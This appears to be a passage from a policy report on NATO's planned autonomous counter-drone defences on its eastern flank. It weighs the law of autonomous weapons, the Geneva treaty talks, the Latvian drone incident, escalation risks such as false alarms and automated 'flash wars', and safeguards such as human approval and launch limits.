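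The ICRC cites the treaties on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines as proof that bans can work. But blinding lasers were banned before they were common, whereas the ICRC describes autonomous weapons as already in use. And five of the eight countries in EFDI's first group (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A ban on weapons that these governments consider essential might not last either.

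### The case against

The simplest objection to requiring human approval for each attack is military necessity. If Russian jamming cuts every link, a defender who insists on approval may have no drones to use, while Russia has apparently already fielded weapons that choose their own targets. Hoskins, who was sceptical about human oversight, told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." This is a convincing prediction of what governments will do, but a weaker justification, because the law of war applies to defenders too, and cable-guided drones and artillery also work under jamming.

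Supporters of autonomy also expect better precision. At a 15 percent hit rate, a unit misses almost six times for every hit, and each miss may explode somewhere else. At 75 percent, it misses once for every three hits. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. Ordinary bombs and shells did much of that damage, so this does not refute the claim that higher hit rates mean fewer misses. But guidance software only helps a weapon hit the chosen target, not choose the right one, so armies could have most of the gain in precision while a person still chose the target.

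Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet. However, Bondar told Nover that the country had no legislation limiting military AI, and that a government white paper, which has no legal force, aimed to avoid such limits while complying with international law.

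Practice may not always match the rules. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, described a strike near Bakhmut about two years earlier by ten drones with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He said pilots who later inspected the area found that the drones had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. His word is the only evidence for this account. If it is true, it undermines the claim of precision, because a weapon that attacks everything it sees makes no distinction and is safe only where there are no civilians, friendly troops or wounded.

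The Ukrainian evidence therefore supports restricting autonomous weapons more than it supports banning them completely or leaving them unrestricted. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has strong reasons to remove humans from the loop, but it has mostly kept them there because the software made too many mistakes. As the software improves, that reason will weaken and legal limits will matter more.

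### What Geneva decided

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. The chair of the convention's expert group told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a faster timetable.

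Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. The parties instead agreed that the expert group would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and they postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Jurist reported that the campaign's count of 98 states in favour of a binding instrument includes some that were only open to negotiating one.

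The Swiss government called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are fair, because governments now have a deadline for a text but any of the 128 parties can still block it. Governments have not settled how much human control the text will require, or whether it will forbid attacks on people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, provisionally describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That could include the drone sent to attack any tank in a square.

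A binding protocol would also take time to come into force. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, took almost three years. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would apply from about 2031, and only to countries that joined. EFDI's first counter-drone systems are due in 2027, so in their early years they will operate under rules that the eight governments agree among themselves.

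## How automated defences could cause escalation

An attack that complies with the law of war can still start a larger war. Escalation means that fighting becomes more intense or spreads, and it can happen without anyone intending it. EFDI would put the sensors and weapons of eight countries close to Russian forces that watch them, jam them and might shoot at them. An officer could act on a false alarm or blame the wrong country for a drone. Automated systems could respond to each other faster than people can follow. Leaders might take more risks with machines than with soldiers, and either side might decide that it had to fire first. The evidence for these dangers is uneven. The best documented one on NATO's border is confusion over who sent a drone.

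### The drones that hit a Latvian fuel depot

In *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis*, Potapkin (2026) recounts that three drones flew from Russia into Latvia early on 7 May 2026. Two came down, and one struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks. Nobody was hurt. Software that traced the drones' course backwards would have pointed to Russia as the attacker, but Ukraine had launched them.

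Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed this three days later and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Jamming or spoofing is a likely cause, but it is harder to prove that Russia meant the drones to leave its territory, because signals intended only to protect St Petersburg could also have sent them off course.

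Officials gave different explanations on the day. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, thought the drones were probably Ukrainian. Officials did not rule out that Russia was using captured Ukrainian drones as a provocation, according to a briefing from the EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament. Russia's defence ministry said it had detected six drones in Latvian airspace and accused Ukraine of attacking St Petersburg from there (The Moscow Times, *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace*, 2026). The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires to protest and denied that Latvia had ever let anyone use its airspace for such attacks.

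Latvia's restraint was sensible, but the circumstances made it easy. Nobody was hurt, the minister suspected a friendly country, and the armed forces had little chance to act. Potapkin reports that their sensors missed the first drone, and residents of Rēzekne could already see and hear the aircraft when the alert arrived. The decision would have been harder if a network had detected every drone and ministers had been offered a target within minutes. The case is therefore good evidence of how confusing an incident can be, but weaker evidence that governments would stay calm with EFDI in place.

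The political aftermath gives ministers a strong reason to want defences that act more automatically, because a government fell over a slow response. Officials first said they had held fire to protect people on the ground. Sprūds then said "Drones must be shot down", and resigned three days after the strike. DW reported that his party left the coalition, so the prime minister lost her majority and then her post. An army inquiry found some shortcomings, but its report is classified, according to nra.lv's *Dronu incidents Rēzeknē; atklāta jauna informācija, ko nedrīkst publicēt* (2026).

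Russia responded only with verbal threats. According to Meduza's *Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service claims Ukraine is planning to launch drones* (2026), the service claimed twelve days after the strike that Ukraine was planning to launch drones from Latvia. It added that it knew the coordinates of "decision-making centers" there and that NATO membership would not protect the country. A stray Ukrainian drone can therefore create friction first when Latvia wonders who attacked it and again when Russia treats Latvia as an accomplice.

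### Defending takes minutes, attribution takes days

A country needs much less information to shoot down a drone over its own territory than to retaliate for the incursion. The defenders need to know where the drone is, that nobody is aboard and where the wreckage might fall. A government that wants to retaliate also needs to know who sent the drone.

On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia with one missile after someone visually identified the target, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces. In August, allied jets destroyed another drone over Latvia, and the armed forces took six days to announce that it was Ukrainian (Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts*). Polish prosecutors needed two days to establish that all three objects that fell on 20 November were cruise missiles, not drones, according to Vigil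 Consilium's *NATO Eastern Flank weekly brief* (2026).

A drone's direction of flight doesn't reliably show who launched it. Schifrin reported in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* that at least half a dozen drones entered the Baltic states in one week in May, and that suspected Ukrainian ones sent Lithuania's leaders to a bunker beneath parliament. A rule that treated every drone arriving from the east as Russian would have been wrong repeatedly that month. EFDI's interceptors can reasonably act within minutes, but no weapon should fire back across the border until investigators have evidence of who launched the drone, which has so far taken days to gather.

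That delay would be intolerable once tanks were crossing the border, but by then there would be little doubt about who was attacking. The harder cases are small, deniable attacks short of an invasion, when a government might face pressure to respond before it knew who was responsible.

### When a false alarm leads to a shot

A false alarm is dangerous only if a person or software responds to it with the wrong weapon. In the earlier example of a border network, one sensor produced about 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. Suppose that after one false alarm in 10,000, a tired officer wrongly approves a strike on Russian territory. The chance of at least one such strike in a year is then about 52 percent. Requiring two independent sensors to agree reduces the false alarms to about 73 a year and the chance of a strike to 0.7 percent.

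The error rate is invented, but the example shows why peacetime is a harder test than war. A border network has to avoid a catastrophic mistake every day for decades, rather than for the months a war may last.

If the same alarms only launched interceptor drones over Latvian fields, the main danger would be that an interceptor missed and crashed in Russia, or hit a light aircraft. Automating defence against drones is therefore much less risky than automating long-range strikes, even if both use the same sensors.

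Human judgement has caught at least one grave false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a malfunction. He used knowledge of how a war would probably begin, which was not built into the warning system. An officer in Estonia could similarly consider whether three drones are a plausible start to an invasion, if the procedure allows time.

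### Machines that react to each other

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear and others, such as the fear that planners will rely on AI recommendations they cannot examine. The term recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply and back up within about half an hour.

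On NATO's border, a chain of automated responses might begin when a scout drone drifts towards Russia. A Russian jammer responds automatically. NATO software classifies the jamming as an attack and sends more drones to find the jammer, and Russian air defences fire at them. Each response is defensible by itself, but together they could take less time than an officer needs to check one target.

How far the chain runs depends on the average number of new actions, $r$, that each action triggers. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total is

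$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each action triggers $r$ responses on average, one action leads to a total of two at $r = 0.5$, counting itself, and ten at $r = 0.9$. At 1 or above, the exchange can keep growing until someone stops it or the weapons run out. Requiring a person's approval lowers $r$, because the person will reject some responses. This helps even if only one side does it, since every chain of responses passes through both sides.

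*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, includes an exploratory wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. This is worrying because it removes people from decisions when the other side may be trying to back down. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

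This was a single wargame with imaginary weapons, so it supports the claim that a flash war could happen but does not show how likely one is. Evidence from Ukraine is also inconclusive. Both armies there use automated systems, but they were already fighting, so nobody can observe whether such systems would have started the war.

EFDI would break most such chains of escalation on NATO's side if people make every decision to use force, as Löwin has promised, except where interceptors are set to fire automatically. A fight between interceptors and unmanned intruders would probably stay small if it took place over allied territory and killed nobody. The danger would rise sharply if the software could also attack a jammer without human approval, because the jammer would have a crew and would probably be in Russia.

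### How commanders respond to losing a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used wargames to test whether the absence of a crew explains such differences in response.

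The study put 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard. The two versions were otherwise the same, and Lin-Greenberg assigned participants to them at random.

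| What the teams did | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a desire to punish | 0 | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Teams that lost a drone chose measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Participants joked about the drone, but an officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

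The split is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If three of them were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment had a one in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed version. In a survey, 158 American officers chose from five responses of increasing severity. They also favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived.

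However, the players were all on the American side, they faced a weaker fictional opponent, and no civilian leader had to answer to voters. Russian commanders might react differently, although the Turkish case is encouraging.

For EFDI, the results apply mainly to incidents before a war, such as Russia shooting down a NATO reconnaissance drone. They have little bearing on an invasion, because weapons in the uncrewed zone would attack crewed Russian vehicles, and Russia would lose soldiers even if NATO lost only machines.

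### Taking more risks because no soldiers are exposed

The same lack of casualties may make leaders more willing to start a confrontation. *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-state crisis* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard and expects conflicts to become more frequent but generally less intense.

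More frequent small clashes raise the overall risk of war unless the chance of each one escalating falls enough to offset the increase. Suppose a border has ten confrontations in a decade, each with a 3 percent chance of becoming a war, or 0.3 expected wars. If drones double the number of confrontations but cut the chance to 1 percent, the expected number of wars falls to 0.2. If they cut the chance only to 2 percent, it rises to 0.4. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case applies to the Baltic.

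Restraint could also invite attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. Russia could exploit NATO's restraint by destroying EFDI's sensors one at a time, with no single loss serious enough to justify a war, until part of the border was unmonitored. NATO would need to replace the drones quickly and decide in advance how many losses would lead to a stronger response.

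RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also suggested that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, so the first finding should not count heavily against EFDI. But the first finding does support keeping NATO's battlegroups near the border, because an attack that killed German or Canadian soldiers would be much harder for their governments to ignore than one that destroyed only sensors.

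### What language models add

Researchers have also had language models make decisions in simulated crises. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with models playing the same roles in a fictional US-China crisis in which a new autonomous weapon misfires. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and concluded that nobody knows what makes such players escalate.

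These experiments reveal little about drones, because the models chose policies for governments from written descriptions, while a drone's software recognises objects in images and steers towards them. The findings would become relevant if headquarters used a language model to recommend responses to an attack. EFDI's developers intend to use one for a different task, translating data between national command systems.

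### The advantage of firing first

Automated defences also create targets worth destroying early. A Russian commander would like to blind NATO's sensors before an attack, and a NATO commander would like to destroy Russian launchers before they fire. If both know this, either may attack first because it fears the other is about to.

Let $D$ be the damage a side avoids by firing first when the enemy really is about to attack, and $W$ the cost of starting a war that would otherwise not have happened. Firing first makes sense, on this simple reckoning, only if the probability of an enemy attack is greater than

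$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

If an unnecessary war is nine times as bad as being hit first, a commander should be at least 90 percent sure that an attack is coming before striking. If being hit first is twice as bad as that assumes, the threshold drops to about 82 percent. If it is half as bad, the threshold rises to about 95 percent.

EFDI could raise or lower the threshold for escalation. A few command centres, large radars and crowded depots would give Russia a small set of targets whose loss would be decisive, while thousands of cheap drones in scattered stores would not. The data backbone is also safer if each country can fight without it, because its loss would not be decisive. Dispersal therefore reduces the danger of war and improves the chances of surviving one, and it does not require Russia's agreement.

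### Kaliningrad and nuclear weapons

EFDI's plan to destroy Russia's three anti-access complexes is the part most likely to create pressure to fire first. Rosenberg did not name the complexes in the interview with Manea, but Donahue said at LandEuro in July 2025 that the allies could now take down Kaliningrad's defences from the ground faster than ever before and had already planned it.

"Early" presumably means in the first hours of a Russian invasion, when the missiles in Kaliningrad would be hindering NATO reinforcements. Neither officer proposed attacking before Russia does. But a Russian planner cannot be sure of that, and a network built to find and overwhelm launchers quickly would be just as useful for a surprise attack.

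Some of these launchers could carry nuclear weapons. Russia keeps Iskander missiles, which can have conventional or nuclear warheads, in Kaliningrad, and in 2018 the Federation of American Scientists reported renovation work at a probable nuclear storage site there. Even if NATO meant to destroy only conventional weapons, a Russian commander who saw Iskanders burning could believe that NATO was trying to disarm Russia's nuclear forces in the region, and might want to use the remaining missiles before losing them.

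Under the nuclear doctrine that Putin revised in November 2024, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Hundreds of attack drones flying towards Kaliningrad to overwhelm its defences would meet that condition, even if none carried more than a few dozen kilograms of explosive.

Russian threats are not a reliable guide to how Russia would respond. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. This is strong evidence that a drone attack on nuclear-capable forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine does not belong to a nuclear alliance, and the bombers were a small part of a large arsenal. Kaliningrad is separated by land from the rest of Russia, so commanders there would have more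 reason to fear losing all their forces.

### Russia's stated reaction

Moscow denies planning to attack NATO, as RBC's *Defense News назвал сроки запуска антидроновой системы НАТО около России* (2026) noted in its report on EFDI's timetable. Moscow's sharpest recent warnings concern an alleged blockade of Kaliningrad. On 30 September, the Russian embassy in Ireland said that if NATO tried to isolate the region, Russia would be ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons" (Meduza's *Russia threatens NATO with a nuclear strike* (2026)). Putin had earlier warned that Russia could level anyone who attacked it, according to *Посольство РФ* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

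The warnings grew more specific on 3 December, when Russia's defence ministry alleged that Britain and France were leading a plan to isolate Kaliningrad by early 2027 with Ukrainian aerial and naval drones, according to IANS's *Russia alleges UK-led plot to blockade Kaliningrad, warns of 'decisive' response* (2026). The ministry promised to use all available forces to protect shipping and territory. Xinhua's *Russia warns against blockade of Kaliningrad region* (2026) reported that Russian media were circulating a supposed transcript of a call between the French and British leaders, which nobody has authenticated. According to an RBC headline two days later, a US envoy dismissed reports of NATO blockade plans as "nonsense".

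There is no good evidence for the alleged plot, and the ministry may mainly have wanted to discourage European support for Ukraine. The accusations still matter for EFDI because any Russian officials who believe them will see the arrival of new drones and sensors in Lithuania as confirmation, and the story could serve as a pretext even if no officials believe it.

Each side is already taking more steps that it calls defensive. On 1 December, the day Estonia closed its land crossings with Russia, Lithuania's president announced that additional military units would go to the Kaliningrad border (Cole, 2026, *NATO Ally Reinforces Border With Putin's Russian Exclave*). Estonia said it was protecting itself from Russian special services, while the Kremlin called the closure an escalation.

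### Extending the zone eastwards

According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's text on EFDI, the uncrewed zone lies along NATO's "no-penetration lines", which an attacker must not cross, and can be "expanded to the east ahead of crisis as authorities change". "Authorities" probably means permissions from governments. The text does not specify where the expansion would stop, which matters greatly for the risk of escalation.

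If a no-penetration line runs 30 kilometres inside Estonia, defenders could move the machines forward to the border without leaving allied territory. This would be lawful and militarily attractive, because a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour would spend another hour under attack and Narva would no longer lie in front of the defences. Russia would object, but it also objects to milder measures such as road closures.

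Even unarmed machines would violate Russian or Belarusian airspace or territory if they crossed the border. Armed drones waiting above Russian troops would come close to being an attack. They would probably be the first thing Russian air defences shot at, and commanders on both sides would then have to decide what the shooting meant while their governments were still trying to prevent a war.

The words "ahead of crisis" are a problem under either interpretation. Governments would have to move the machines while intelligence was still ambiguous, and the movement could turn a suspicious Russian exercise into a real crisis. Waiting is also risky, because machines still in a warehouse when tanks arrive are useless. A sensible compromise would be to place sensors and obstacles at the border permanently, so that their presence signals nothing new, and to keep armed drones farther back. NATO could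 also state publicly that the zone ends at the border in peacetime, which would barely constrain planners if they never meant to cross it.

### Whether denial makes war less likely

The planners mainly respond to these worries by saying that a weak border is more dangerous than an automated one. They argue that weakness might invite an attack, and that retaking lost territory under nuclear threats would be a far greater escalation than defending the border from the start. Better sensors could also prevent mistakes. Lin-Greenberg describes research on "deterrence by detection", in which scholars argue that drones calm crises by showing what the other side is really doing.

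The argument is convincing if EFDI lowers the risk of a deliberate attack by more than it raises the risk of an accidental war. Suppose it cut the yearly risk of a Russian attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. War would then be less likely overall as long as accidents added less than one percentage point to the yearly risk. The published accounts estimate neither the reduction nor the added risk, so the planners' case is good in principle but has not been shown to hold.

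Their case is also stronger for some parts of EFDI than for others. Ditches, sensors and short-range drones threaten only an army that enters allied territory. The ability to strike Kaliningrad within hours, break through Russian defences and threaten something Russia values could frighten a Russian government that had no intention of attacking. Those abilities may be necessary to reinforce the Baltic states, but classifying them as denial does not make them harmless. Governments could build the defensive belt first and keep separate, stricter control over the long-range weapons.

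### Safeguards

The American and Russian militaries set up a telephone line in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes over Ukraine. Such a line helps only if the people on it know what happened and the other side believes them. In the Rēzekne case, a line to Kyiv would have been more useful than one to Moscow, because Ukraine knew where it had sent its drones. A prompt answer might have spared Latvia three days of doubt. But Ukraine may hesitate to share this information while an attack is under way. Even in August, Latvia would not name the drone model it had identified, to protect Ukrainian operations.

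Keeping NATO's armed drones ten kilometres from the border in peacetime would delay them only slightly, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need six extra minutes to reach it. But software that enforces the limit with satellite navigation would fail under spoofing, which may have sent the Ukrainian drones into Latvia. Each drone would need a second way of finding its position, and should turn west when the two positions differ. Poland is planning a flight-restriction zone on its eastern border to make shoot-downs easier, Vigil Consilium reports. The zone would reduce false alarms by keeping out some legitimate aircraft, but crews might then fire more readily at any aircraft that remained.

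EFDI could have an automatic pause, like the one that stops trading on stock exchanges after a steep fall. In peacetime, the system could be limited to launching ten interceptors in five minutes before an officer had to renew permission. This would end a runaway exchange of fire early, but Russia could use up the limit with ten decoys. The limit would therefore have to rise in a war. A named official should make that change, because players in RAND's wargame showed how tempting it is to raise autonomy as a gesture.

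The most valuable safeguard is probably a set of firing rules that the allies agree on before a crisis. A local officer could have authority to shoot down an unmanned intruder over allied territory. Attacks on crewed aircraft or on anything across the border would need approval from national leaders, and strikes on Kaliningrad would need a decision by the allies' heads of government. Waiting for these higher approvals could give an attacker the time it needs for a fait accompli, so the leaders would have to rehearse the decisions and be reachable at any hour.

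NATO can adopt safety rules such as buffers and launch limits without waiting for Russia to do the same. In a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations, experts considered safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and ships near China. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them, Breaking Defense reported. The same reasoning applies to NATO's border, because a buffer or a launch limit prevents the alliance's own mistakes whatever Russia does. It cannot prevent Russian mistakes, or reassure a Russian commander who expects an attack on Kaliningrad and thinks the missiles there must be fired before they are lost.
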